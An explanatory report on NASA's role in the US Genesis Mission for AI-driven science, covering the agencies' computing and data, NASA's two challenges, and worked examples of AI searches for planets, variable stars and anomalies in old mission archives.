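# NASA's part in the Genesis Mission, the US programme to speed up science with AI

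## What the Genesis Mission is and why NASA and the Department of Energy need each other

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump created it by Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025. It is unrelated to NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which collected solar wind particles. The Department of Energy (DOE) is building the programme's shared computing system. DOE runs 17 national laboratories and owns three of the world's four fastest supercomputers. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) coordinates the participating agencies.

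NASA announced its support for the Genesis Mission on July 22, 2026. It wants to find new results in decades of stored data and develop complex space systems faster than usual engineering methods allow. DOE has far more computing power than NASA, while NASA has the data and experience of what happens to hardware in space.

### What the executive order set out to do

In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump compared the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb and helped give rise to DOE and its laboratories. Federal agencies hold what Trump called the world's largest collection of scientific datasets. The order's premise is that if DOE connects those datasets to its supercomputers in one secure system, researchers can train AI models on them and use the models to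 test hypotheses and automate parts of their work.

That system is the American Science and Security Platform. Trump gave the Secretary of Energy 60 days to list at least 20 problems of national importance, now known as the National Science and Technology Challenges. The Secretary had 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one of them. Participating agencies are to use the platform for research on the challenges, as far as the law and their budgets allow.

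Trump's order lists six priority fields, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, but not spaceflight. It does not mention NASA by name, but it allows agencies to propose challenges of their own.

The programme's best-known aim, to double the productivity of American research within a decade, comes from the Department of Energy's press release *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), issued the same day as the order, which does not include this aim either. Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year. It will be hard to tell whether the country is on course, because the release contains no unit of scientific productivity and no baseline. The White House's later *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives the aim as doubling research "output", which a country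 could do by spending twice as much, with no gain in productivity.

Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, told a committee of the House of Representatives in December 2025 how its progress could be measured. Clare Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025) lists his measures as AI computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, how well the models solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. These mostly track equipment and uptake, so a laboratory could do well on all of them without discovering anything.

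At the same hearing, Gil spoke of AI models that run 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster than traditional systems. Speedups of that size usually apply to one step of a project, and the other steps limit the total gain. If a calculation takes up half of a project's time, making it 1,000 times faster makes the whole project just under twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. If the calculation takes up only a tenth of the time, the project speeds up by about 11%. This limit matters a good deal for NASA, whose engineers spend years building and testing hardware.

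### The kinds of AI involved

A *foundation model* is an AI model that developers train on a large, broad body of data and then adapt to many specific tasks. A model trained on years of solar images, for example, might need only a little more training to forecast flares or outline sunspots. Foundation models are useful when scientists have few labelled examples, because the model has already learned what the data generally look like.

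*Agentic AI* carries out a multi-step task by planning, using tools and acting on the results. For example, to find out whether a star has a planet, such a system might fetch the star's brightness record from an archive, search that record for regular dips, check a second telescope's data for the same dips and write up what it found. An early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so the scientist needs a record of the steps as well as the answer.

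A *surrogate model* is a fast AI approximation of a slow computer simulation, trained on that simulation's results. Engineers could simulate the heating of a returning capsule for a few thousand combinations of speed and angle, train a surrogate on the results, and get estimates for the combinations in between almost instantly. The estimates are much less trustworthy for speeds or angles well outside the simulated range.

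In *physics-informed AI*, the training or structure of the model includes known physical laws, so that its outputs tend to respect them. One common method is to add a penalty during training:

total error = mismatch with the data + weight × violation of the physical law

A model that predicts an orbiter's path would then score badly for a forecast in which the craft gained energy from nowhere. In slides from March 2026, the Department of Energy described the approach as a way to ensure that predictions are physically consistent. That description is a little too strong for the penalty method, because a model's predictions can still violate physical laws slightly if this improves the fit to the data. The developers have to choose how heavily to weight the penalty.

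### From the order to the Washington summit

DOE looked for partners in industry first. On December 18, 2025, it announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists the signatories and describes them as "interested in collaborating". Some already had projects with the national laboratories, while others had only answered a request for information.

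The first list of challenges followed on February 12, 2026. Most of its 26 entries concerned DOE's own work, such as fusion, the power grid, particle accelerators and the nuclear stockpile. Some set numerical targets. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) reports that DOE wanted AI to help deliver nuclear reactors at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. The entry closest to NASA's interests was probably one on unifying physics "from quarks to the cosmos".

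On March 17 DOE opened a $293 million call for proposals, which it announced in *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026). Teams could apply for a small nine-month award to show that AI gave them a measurable advantage in some piece of research, or for a larger three-year award.

At the first Genesis Mission Summit, in Washington on July 22, DOE named 278 projects it had selected from the call. The White House announced that more than 15 agencies would now contribute to the programme, which had begun as DOE's alone, and published new challenges, including NASA's. NASA therefore joined eight months after the order, when the platform was already under construction and the first round of DOE's project money had gone to other subjects.

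### What each agency has

DOE's laboratories employ roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. Many of them work on things that are too dangerous, too costly or too slow to study by trial and error, such as reactors and nuclear weapons, so the department has become very good at simulation. It also owns three of the five supercomputers in the world that had passed one exaflop, or a billion billion calculations a second, on the standard test used for the June 2026 TOP500 ranking (TOP500, 2026).

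NASA's most powerful computer is Athena, which went into service in January 2026 at the Ames Research Center in California. NASA gives Athena's peak performance as 20.13 petaflops.

| Machine | Where it is | Peak speed (petaflops) | Multiple of Athena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athena | NASA Ames, California | 20.13 | 1 |
| Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory, Illinois | 1,980 | 98 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Tennessee | 2,056 | 102 |
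| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, California | 2,821 | 140 |

So a single large DOE machine has about 100 times the peak speed of NASA's best. The June figures still hold for the leading machines. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that the top ten did not change in the November 2026 list. DOE's new machine Lux, developed with the chipmaker AMD, entered that list in 14th place, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026).

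Peak speed is what a machine could do in theory. Frontier reached 1,353 petaflops on the standard test, about two thirds of its peak, so comparing that measured figure with Athena's peak would understate the gap between them. El Capitan is a doubtful comparison because it belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. NASA is more likely to use Frontier and Aurora, which belong to DOE's Office of Science.

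The ranking is based on high-precision arithmetic, which simulations need. Developers can train most AI models with less precise and much faster arithmetic, and a machine that excels at one kind may be ordinary at the other. The Chinese machine at the top of the June list came only fourth on a test that mixes the two. The factor of 100 is therefore a fair guide to how much more simulation DOE can do on one machine, but a rougher guide to how much more AI work it can do.

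NASA already has substantial computing resources. Its computing centre serves more than 1,500 users and has several systems, including Cabeus, which it built for AI and similar work. The centre can hold 1,400 petabytes of its users' results (a petabyte is one million gigabytes). All the mission and research data that NASA wants to search with AI come to a little over 150 petabytes, so storage does not look like the bottleneck.

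A computer reading one gigabyte every second would still need nearly five years just to read 150 petabytes once. NASA attributes the difficulty to the data's complexity as well as its scale. The records come from telescopes, satellites, orbiters, landers and aeronautics programmes, and some of the discoveries NASA hopes for depend on connecting data from different missions.

DOE has handled larger collections than NASA's. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York developed a foundation model for nuclear and particle physics in a study that used 300 petabytes of data, twice the size of NASA's collection. This is encouraging, but the Brookhaven data came from one particle collider, while NASA's came from many instruments that different teams designed for different purposes. Much of the work will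 therefore go into making NASA's records comparable before any model can learn from them together.

DOE has good reason to want data like these. Gil told the House committee that "the data is the heart of the equation", and that someone would have to go through science field by field to prepare datasets for AI. At Brookhaven in February he said that for a problem to be suitable, the model's performance should keep improving as developers enlarge the model and give it more data. Some problems are unsuitable from the start because the data do not exist. NASA has already collected a great deal of data in astronomy and Earth science, but only experiments will show whether models keep improving with more of it.

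NASA also has problems to solve and people who understand them. DOE has overlooked the need for such people before. Gil said at Brookhaven that the project behind the first American exascale computer had succeeded, but had centred too much on DOE's computing office and given too little attention to what physicists, chemists and biologists would do with the machine. NASA can tell a computing laboratory which questions are worth a month on Frontier, and it can check the answers. Engineers cannot know whether a simulated landing is realistic until they compare it with a real one, and NASA has measurements from real landings.

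DOE has no spare computing capacity to offer. Gil said in February that the laboratories did not have enough computing for the Genesis Mission as it then stood, and called the gap between what researchers could use and what DOE had "massive". In June he was still asking for a new generation of AI supercomputers to work alongside the simulation machines, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). NASA joined in July, along with other agencies that want time on the same computers.

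## What NASA announced on July 22, 2026

NASA published a press release of seven short paragraphs on the day of the Washington summit. According to the headline, NASA "joins" the Genesis Mission. The release describes only one thing NASA had already done, which was to introduce new National Science and Technology Challenges. Its verbs show that almost everything else NASA would contribute was under way, planned or possible.

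| NASA's wording | What it refers to | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "introduced" | New challenges for the Genesis Mission | Done |
| "is supporting" | The Genesis Mission as a whole | Under way, in an unspecified form |
| "is exploring" | How NASA's missions, data and expertise can support the challenges and help develop AI tools | Under way |
| "will explore" | How AI can find new results in more than 150 petabytes of data | Planned |
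| "can shorten" | The path from an idea for a space system to a working one, with DOE's computing and AI | Possible |
| "could help" | Scientists who want to connect data from different missions and instruments | Possible |

"Exploring" might mean that a team is already testing models on old mission data, or that a few people have met to discuss the idea. NASA gives no example, so readers can't tell which. The wording is also broad enough to include helping with other agencies' challenges, not only NASA's own.

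NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman was equally cautious in his written statement. He called the programme "an opportunity" to turn NASA's data, missions and expertise into faster science and stronger engineering. His one firm commitment was that NASA would apply its research and development to other government initiatives, which he did not name. The White House printed his statement word for word in its own release, so the two releases count as one source for his views.

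The caution seems right to me for an agency with no results to report yet.

The White House said in its release that NASA and DOE "will apply" AI to the archive, whereas NASA had promised only to explore how AI might help.

### The challenge on mission data

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* is the official list of all 33 challenges. For each one, it describes the problem, a proposed use of AI, the reasons for involving particular agencies and the expected benefit to the country.

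In its entry on data, "Mining Decades of Space Mission Data for Discovery", NASA says it has collected more data about Earth and the cosmos than any other institution, and that people have "truly examined" only a fraction of it. As evidence, NASA cites discoveries of planets, brief events and physical phenomena in data that scientists had thought fully analysed. The entry contains no estimate of the fraction examined. An estimate would be hard to make, because astronomers may have searched an image thoroughly for one kind of object and never looked for anything else.

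NASA and DOE plan to combine observations, experiments and simulations from different instruments and missions, and to use AI to find patterns, improve predictions and suggest hypotheses. NASA highlighted astrophysics, Earth observation and space weather, the changing conditions in space caused by solar activity. The proposed methods include agentic, generative and physics-informed AI, as well as multimodal AI, which handles several kinds of data together. These cover most current approaches, so NASA and DOE do not seem to have settled on a method.

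The official entry for this challenge includes aeronautics research in the 150 petabytes, so some of the "space data" is about aircraft. The White House's summary doesn't mention aeronautics research.

### The challenge on space systems

"Ensuring American Space Superiority" is about engineering. American operations are extending from low Earth orbit into cislunar space, the region between Earth and the Moon, and NASA needs more complex equipment sooner than its usual methods can deliver. The entry covers spacecraft, surface systems, communications, logistics, forecasting of the space environment and autonomous operations. These depend on one another, so NASA wants to design, test and qualify many of them at the same time.

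According to the Department of Energy's list, AI "will compress" the time it takes to turn an idea into a system that crews can rely on, without any loss of safety or performance. NASA's own release uses the weaker "can shorten" and leaves out the promise about preserving safety. Preserving safety is the difficult part, because much of the time NASA spends on a new system goes into showing that it is safe to fly.

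The official entry also lists a Moon base, more efficient propulsion, processors for extreme environments and faster calculation of critical flight information, none of which appear in NASA's release. At the summit, Isaacman said that getting beyond the limits of chemical propulsion would be part of NASA's strategy for the programme, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The official entry does not specify which kind of engine NASA has in mind.

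For both challenges, the list sets out what each agency would bring.

| | Mission data | Space systems |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | More than 150 petabytes of data, research problems, experience in managing data, and expertise in developing foundation models | Science, technology and mission data, operational experience, and engineering problems from the return to the Moon |
| DOE | Scientific data, high-performance computing, specialised AI models, AI workflows, and methods from its existing challenges | The same, with materials science as one named source of methods |

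NASA would contribute more than data, because it already knows how to build foundation models. The two entries describe DOE's contribution in nearly identical words. Yet searching old telescope images and qualifying a lunar habitat are very different jobs, which would probably need different models and specialists from DOE. The repeated wording suggests that the agencies had agreed to work together but had not yet decided who would do what.

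### Why an engineering challenge is listed under emerging threats

The official list has five themes, and the space systems challenge comes under "Protecting the Nation from Emerging Threats". The other eight challenges under that theme concern biological threats, nuclear weapons and materials, the design of weapon components, and insecure software. Each involves the Department of War (the current name of the Department of Defense), the Department of Homeland Security or the National Nuclear Security Administration. The space challenge involves only NASA and the Department of Energy. The Department of Energy also presents it as a joint effort on its web page for the challenge, *Ensuring American Space Superiority*.

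The classification shows that the government wants to present faster space engineering as a matter of national security. Some of the entry's language fits that aim, such as the claims that space is becoming "more contested" and that the country that operates best there will have "unmatched freedom of action", including the ability to protect its satellites. NASA left "contested" out of its own release and described space only as more crowded and dynamic.

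The entry lists no role for the Space Force and no classified dataset, and its tasks for NASA are ones that a civilian Moon programme would need anyway, so it does not show that this is a military project. It also does not rule out military use of the results. A faster way to qualify a spacecraft part would probably interest the Department of War too, and Isaacman's offer to share NASA's research with other government initiatives is broad enough to include military ones.

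There may also be a technical reason for the grouping, although no agency has given one. The challenge on weapon components is meant to speed up design, simulation, testing and certification, which is close to what NASA wants for spacecraft. Another challenge in the group, on materials for nuclear deterrence, is meant as a model for civilian manufacturing, including aerospace. NASA could use methods that DOE first developed for weapons.

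The themes are loose. For example, the White House put the weapons design challenge under industrial strength, while the official list has it under threats. The White House release also describes NASA's data challenge but not its space systems challenge. This omission means little, because the release introduces its selection with "These challenges include" and leaves 16 of the 33 official challenges without a description. It describes 18 challenges, but one of them, on natural resources, does not appear under that title in the official list.

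### How 26 challenges became 33

NASA's two challenges were new in July. The Department of Energy's February list, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, has 26 entries, none of them on space missions. DOE issued that list alone and justified its choices by citing its own laboratories, data and expertise.

Going by the titles, 21 of the 26 February challenges remain in the new list of 33, a few with a new name or a wider scope. The other five, all about nuclear work, no longer appear under their old titles, and 12 titles are new. FedScoop describes the additions as a mix of wholly new challenges and subsets of existing ones. Neither of NASA's challenges has an obvious predecessor, although the challenge on unifying physics also involves surveys of the cosmos.

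Sources also differ on how many agencies now take part. NASA, the White House and GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) give the number as "more than 15", while FedScoop gives it as 20. Both can be true, but FedScoop does not list all 20. The total may depend on whether one counts a body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separately from the Department of Commerce, to which it belongs. "More than 15" is the safer figure because it comes from the agencies themselves.

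Sources also disagree about who leads the programme. NASA's release names OSTP as the leader, while *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) still called the programme a DOE-led effort in November.

### What NASA left out

NASA's release gives no budget, deadlines or named datasets, and it mentions no office in charge of the work or signed agreement with DOE. The only contacts are two press officers at NASA headquarters. The official list adds the fields that the data come from, such as astrophysics, planetary science and the study of the Sun's influence on the solar system, but does not name an archive to start with.

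Some other agencies were more specific than NASA. The Department of Defense expected to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop, which gives no figure for NASA. The drug discovery challenge aims, within ten years, to halve the time it takes to bring a new treatment to patients. NASA's challenges have no comparable target. Their only large number, 150 petabytes, is the size of the archive.

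The challenge on veterans' health involves a more developed partnership. The Department of Veterans Affairs has worked with DOE since 2016, and copies of its clinical and genetic data are already in a secure computing system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where researchers can analyse them on the Frontier supercomputer. The collaboration has produced more than 50 scientific publications. Neither of NASA's entries cites data already at a DOE laboratory or an earlier project with DOE, though NASA may have both.

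### What has appeared since July

On August 4, NIST announced it had signed a memorandum of understanding with DOE's Office of Science and named two projects, each due to last two years. One aims to use AI to increase drone production capacity tenfold. No similar agreement between NASA and DOE was publicly known by early December 2026. The two agencies may have signed one without publishing it, or they may be relying on an older agreement.

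The Department of Energy's public pages do not supply the missing details either. *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the department's main page for the programme, had no NASA item in its short news list after an update on September 18, and its section on funding opportunities read "watch this space". On a separate page about the challenges, the department features nine examples of work at its laboratories and by teams it funds, on subjects such as reactors, critical minerals and quantum sensors, but none comes under either of NASA's challenges. The page shows only selected examples, so the absence of NASA's challenges is only weak evidence that work on them has not begun.

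The timing of the Department of Energy's (DOE's) first funding round is a better explanation. DOE's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026), written for applicants in March, lists the topics open to proposals as a subset of the February challenges plus some needs common to the whole programme. Research teams therefore could not apply under NASA's challenges, which did not yet exist. Some of the winning projects may still produce methods that NASA can use.

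The Department of Energy (DOE) announced 18 more awards on October 8, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the department's newer term for much of what it had earlier called AI, so a search for later documents needs to include both terms. In the March answers, DOE said it planned to update the topics in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, by amending the call or issuing a new one. If DOE includes NASA's two challenges in that update, research teams would have their first chance to seek money from this DOE funding programme to work on them.

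## Finding planets, brief events and anomalies in old mission data

According to NASA's figures for fiscal 2024, its five science divisions held 150.6 petabytes of data in 54,532 datasets. Most of those petabytes are observations of Earth.

| Field | Volume in 2024 (petabytes) | Share of total | Expected by 2030 (petabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth science | 127.7 | 85% | 400 |
| Astrophysics | 15.7 | 10% | 70 |
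| Planetary science | 3.9 | 3% | 24 |
| Heliophysics (the Sun and its influence) | 3.2 | 2% | 35 |
| Biological and physical sciences | 0.24 | 0.2% | 0.75 |
| Total | 150.6 | | 530 |

The July announcement's figure of "more than 150 petabytes" probably comes from this count and is now too low. The count is two years old and leaves out aeronautics research, which the official challenge includes. By September 30, 2025, NASA's Earth science archive alone held 178.7 petabytes and was growing by 160 terabytes a day. Some of the increase may be duplicate copies, which the 2024 figures exclude.

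Earth science has 11 archive centres. Planetary science has six, each for a different subject, plus a facility for navigation data. Astrophysics has three repositories for mission data. One, the Mikulski Archive for Space Telescopes, holds data from Hubble and from TESS, the satellite NASA launched in 2018 to look for planets around other stars.

At least 17.7 petabytes of this data came from partners and other outside sources. The largest dataset on NASA's list of Earth data from completed missions is from Sentinel-1B, a European radar satellite. It holds 6.4 petabytes, more than all the planetary science data.

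Scientists were making discoveries in old data long before the current AI models existed. NASA's *Old Missions, New Discoveries* describes a 2024 study of measurements that Voyager 2 made as it flew past Uranus in 1986. The researchers found that the solar wind had squeezed the planet's magnetic field just before the spacecraft arrived, which happens only about 4% of the time, so scientists had based their picture of the field on unusual conditions for 38 years. In another case, archaeologists found a lost Mayan city in laser scans of Mexico, including some that NASA had made from the air in 2013. Researchers made both finds by asking a new question of the data. AI is most useful when scientists already know the question and have too many records to check by hand.

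### Why the records are hard to combine

TESS and Hubble record the sky in very different detail. *ExoMiner++ 2.0* (Martinho, Valizadegan and colleagues, 2026) gives the width of a TESS pixel as 21 arcseconds. *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts* (O'Ryan and Gómez, 2025) uses Hubble pictures 7.5 arcseconds wide, each 150 by 150 pixels. One TESS pixel therefore covers nearly eight times the area of one of these pictures, which can show the arms of a galaxy. If TESS records a star dimming, Hubble might show several stars in the same spot, any of which could be responsible.

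The missions also differ in how often they observe the same part of the sky. TESS watches one strip of sky for about 27 days. It took full images every 30 minutes at first, later every 10 minutes, and now takes them every 200 seconds. NEOWISE, an infrared space telescope that NASA used to track asteroids, observed most parts of the sky about a dozen times over a few days and then returned six months later, so it could miss a star that flared and faded between visits.

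Such schedules can also create false patterns. *VarWISE* (Paz, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2026) used AI to search the NEOWISE data for objects that change in brightness. Of 229 objects checked after the AI classed them as Cepheids, stars that pulsate regularly, 42 had supposed periods close to six months or a year, which suspiciously matches the telescope's schedule.

Calibration errors can go unnoticed for years. After the NEOWISE telescope had stopped observing, Paz and colleagues discovered that its software sometimes records a star near the edge of a bright gas cloud as much fainter than it is. An AI model could easily misclassify this error as a real change in the star, and a model trained on several archives would be exposed to the errors in all of them.

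Researchers often avoid these problems by using less data. O'Ryan and Gómez used Hubble images from only one camera and one colour filter so that the pictures would be comparable. This suited their search, but NASA and DOE want to combine data from different instruments and missions.

Some of the data is also hard for software to reach. In 2024, only 640 of the 13,620 planetary datasets on NASA's own servers had an interface that let programs request them, compared with 8,350 of 13,840 in the cloud.

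### A planet search, step by step

When a planet passes in front of its star, it blocks a little of the light:

fraction of light blocked = (planet's radius ÷ star's radius)²

Astronomers call a planet's passage in front of its star a transit. Jupiter is about a tenth as wide as the Sun, so a distant observer would see the Sun dim by about 1% during Jupiter's transit. Earth would dim it by about 0.01%.

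TESS measures the brightness of selected stars every two minutes. Software at NASA's Ames Research Center removes changes caused by the spacecraft from each record, then searches for dips in brightness that repeat at regular intervals. If it finds some, it cuts the record into pieces, each covering one orbit of the possible planet, and lays them on top of each other. The dips line up and the random noise partly cancels out, falling to about a third with nine dips.

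A repeating dip is still weak evidence of a planet, because two stars that orbit and eclipse each other can produce one too. To tell the difference, astronomers compare odd-numbered dips with even-numbered ones, because two unequal stars block different amounts of light as they take turns in front. They also look for a second, shallower dip halfway through the orbit, and check whether the target star or a neighbour dimmed.

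ExoMiner++, a neural network from Ames, takes the results of these checks as inputs and gives each signal a score between 0 and 1. *ExoMiner++ on TESS with Transfer Learning from Kepler* (Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of eclipsing stars that a simple version of the network, given only the dips in brightness, scored at 0.88, meaning a likely planet. A version also given the slower changes in brightness between dips scored the pair at 0.09. Those slower changes occurred because each star's gravity was stretching the other, which a planet would be much too light to do.

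The team trained the network on signals that astronomers had already explained. Many came from Kepler, NASA's earlier planet-hunting telescope, which observed one patch of sky for years and so produced clearer examples. The team then ran ten versions of the network on the unexplained TESS signals and averaged their scores.

| Stage of the search | Number left |
|---|---|
| Repeating dips found by the software | 204,729 |
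| Signals that astronomers had not yet explained | 147,567 |
| Signals that ExoMiner++ rated as likely planets | 7,330 |
| Signals that did not match a known candidate | 427 |
| Separate events, after merging repeat sightings | 288 |
| Events with at least three dips and a yes from all ten versions | 91 |
| New candidates after experts checked them by hand | 50 |

Most of the 7,330 signals belonged to candidates that astronomers already knew about. The experts rejected 41 of the last 91 events, mostly because the star was a duplicate or an error in the star catalogue, which a network that looks only at dips in brightness could not have detected.

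The remaining 50 are candidates, and the paper reports no confirmed planets among them. To confirm one, astronomers usually observe the star again from the ground to check that the dip comes from the right star. They may then measure how strongly the star wobbles, which gives the planet's mass.

During 2024, follow-up work by other astronomers settled the status of 293 signals that ExoMiner++ had not been trained on, which gave the team a small independent test. The network had correctly classified 147 of the 151 signals that turned out to be planets, but only 95 of the 142 false ones, so about 76% of the signals it classified as planets were real.

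Valizadegan and colleagues compare this with about 50% for the official candidate list. The comparison somewhat favours the network because it includes 87 signals already marked as ambiguous on the list. Without them, the official list was right about 151 of 206 signals, or 73%, and missed none of the planets. The 293 signals came from only 72 objects, because TESS often observes the same object several times.

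The method has been used for longer on Kepler data. According to *ExoNet* (2026), a paper on a newer classifier, a neural network by Christopher Shallue and Andrew Vanderburg led to the discovery of the planet Kepler-90i, and the original ExoMiner later validated 301 Kepler planets. Validating a planet means showing statistically that other explanations are very unlikely, and does not require measuring its mass. *ExoNet* also describes a recent search that produced 1,595 high-confidence TESS candidates. That search used only measured properties of the dips and stars and did not give a neural network the brightness records, so the most elaborate model may not always be necessary.

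In January 2026 Martinho and colleagues extended the Ames method to TESS's full images, which cover many more stars. Out of 151,616 unexplained signals, 2,831 scored above 0.5 and 926 above 0.9. Some of these belong to known planets or candidates. Only 58 of the 2,831 would be small enough to be rocky, and most have orbits shorter than 27 days, because a planet with a long orbit rarely passes in front of its star often enough for TESS to detect it.

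The new version also had a map of neighbouring stars to help deal with the large pixels. It identified 94% of false signals from nearby stars, up from 92%, but 87% of real planets, down from 91%. The loss seems to outweigh the gain, although the team had not yet tuned the new design.

TESS has produced more than 7,500 planet candidates but only a little over 600 confirmed planets. Astronomers have too little telescope time to check every candidate, so a good classifier helps mainly by ranking the most promising ones first.

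### Why rare objects cause so many false alarms

Suppose a survey covers 1,000,000 stars, of which 1,000 have planets it could detect. A classifier finds 95% of those planets and wrongly flags 1% of the other stars. It will flag 950 real planets and 9,990 stars without one:

share of candidates that are real = 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

The result improves quickly as the false-alarm rate falls.

| False-alarm rate | Real planets flagged | False candidates | Share that are real |
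|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% |

Overall accuracy is a bad way to judge a search for rare objects. The classifier in the top row is right for 99% of the stars, but more than nine out of ten of its candidates are not planets. A program that always answered "no planet" would be right for 99.9% of the stars and would never find anything. Better measures are the share of candidates that are real and the share of real objects that the search missed.

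Researchers can usually reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score, but they then miss some planets. Martinho and colleagues give an example based on the earlier ExoMiner++, in which 56 of 1,000 signals come from planets. With a strict threshold, the network flags 47 signals, two of them wrongly, and misses 11 planets.

In that example, about 5.6% of the signals are planets, compared with 0.1% of the stars in the survey of a million, because the search software has already removed most stars without a repeating dip. With the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, about 85% of the flagged signals would be planets. Removing unlikely candidates early can help as much as building a better network.

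### Changing stars in the NEOWISE data

The NEOWISE search began with about 200 billion detections. Paz and colleagues first grouped them by position to work out which belonged to the same object. This produced 456 million objects and took 91 hours on 308 processor cores.

A neural network then looked for changes in brightness and flagged 40 million objects. Many were noise or errors, especially where the network's confidence was low. The team applied statistical tests, which were stricter in the crowded plane of the Milky Way, and kept 1,918,082 objects. A second AI model sorted most of these into types of star or galaxy. The final high-confidence catalogue has 457,080 objects, about half of them not previously known to vary.

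The sorting model scored 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure when tested on known objects. The results varied much more when the team checked samples of new objects from the high-confidence catalogue by hand.

| Type of object | Number checked | Number that held up well |
|---|---|---|
| Widely separated eclipsing stars | 262 | 262 |
| Close eclipsing stars | 110 | 107 |
| Stellar outbursts | 149 | 137 |
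| Young stars | 81 | 69 |
| Active galaxies | 84 | 67 |
| Supernovae | 212 | 18 |

Only 8% of the supposed supernovae were convincing, close to the 9% in the imaginary planet survey and for a similar reason. The network picked out brief events, and the team labelled any in a known galaxy as a supernova, without using the sorting model. But many galaxies have a central black hole that flickers as it swallows gas, and these flickering black holes are much more common than visible supernovae. Most of the false cases looked like ordinary flickering. Another 75 might show part of a supernova, though the team thought most of those were flickering too.

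Astronomers could use this catalogue almost as it stands to find eclipsing stars, but they would have to look through about 12 entries to find a good supernova candidate. The checks used existing records and images, not new observations, so even the objects that did well in them are not confirmed in the way a planet with a measured mass is.

### Odd galaxies in the Hubble archive

O'Ryan and Gómez, who work at the European Space Agency, started with far fewer examples. They had three pictures of what they wanted to find, which was discs of dust around young stars, seen from the side. They trained a neural network called AnomalyMatch on these and on ordinary images, then used it to rank other pictures by how unusual they looked. A person labelled some of the top results, and the network was trained again.

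The search soon turned up other anomalies, such as colliding galaxies and gravitational lenses, in which the gravity of a nearer galaxy bends the light of a more distant one into an arc. The researchers added these to the examples. By the end they had 375 pictures of anomalies and 1,025 of ordinary objects, along with about 99,000 unlabelled pictures.

The network took 2.5 days to rank all 99.6 million pictures. The researchers looked at the top 5,000 and removed repeat images of the same objects, which left 1,339. O'Ryan classified these by eye and looked for earlier publications about them.

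They found no mention in the literature of 810 of the 1,339. About 100 of these seem to be ordinary galaxies that the network ranked too highly, so roughly 700 new anomalies is a fairer estimate. The new anomalies include 417 galaxy mergers and 86 possible gravitational lenses. The lenses remain unconfirmed because a spiral arm can look much like an arc of bent light.

The search was originally meant to find new dust discs, but it found only two, both already known. The researchers point out that Hubble rarely photographs such discs by accident, since astronomers have to request each observation. The number of anomalies the search missed is unknown, because the researchers did not check the pictures ranked below the top 5,000.

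In both the Hubble and NEOWISE searches, people had to choose comparable images, find good examples and check the results. A faster computer would not have done much of this work, and neither search needed one of the world's largest computers. DOE's computers would be more useful for training one large model on many archives at once.

### What AI agents could add

The AI agents that NASA and DOE want to use on the archive could do some of the work that people did in these searches. For each possible planet, an agent could fetch images from other telescopes, look for a neighbouring star bright enough to explain the dip, check for duplicates in the star catalogue and search for earlier publications. It could then give an astronomer a short file with the evidence for and against, which would be very useful for a list with 9,990 false candidates.

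The more ambitious idea is for agents to suggest hypotheses and decide what to look for. Recent evidence suggests they are not yet reliable at this kind of work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether six models could do its employees' jobs, using 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

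Epoch AI published results for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in that round met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two that led its index of AI capabilities.

The kinds of mistakes the models made matter more here than their scores. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

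These would be serious weaknesses in an archive search. O'Ryan and Gómez found colliding galaxies and lenses by chance while looking for discs, and widened the search to include them. An agent told to find discs might have thrown them out as errors. Paz and colleagues found the fault in the NEOWISE software because they looked closely at a few objects that seemed wrong. If agents prefer their own work, they should not be the only judges of the candidates they find.

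However, some astronomical work may suit agents better than Epoch AI's tasks, which were not in astronomy. For example, whether a star appears twice in a catalogue has a clear answer, unlike the quality of a research article, which is partly a matter of taste.

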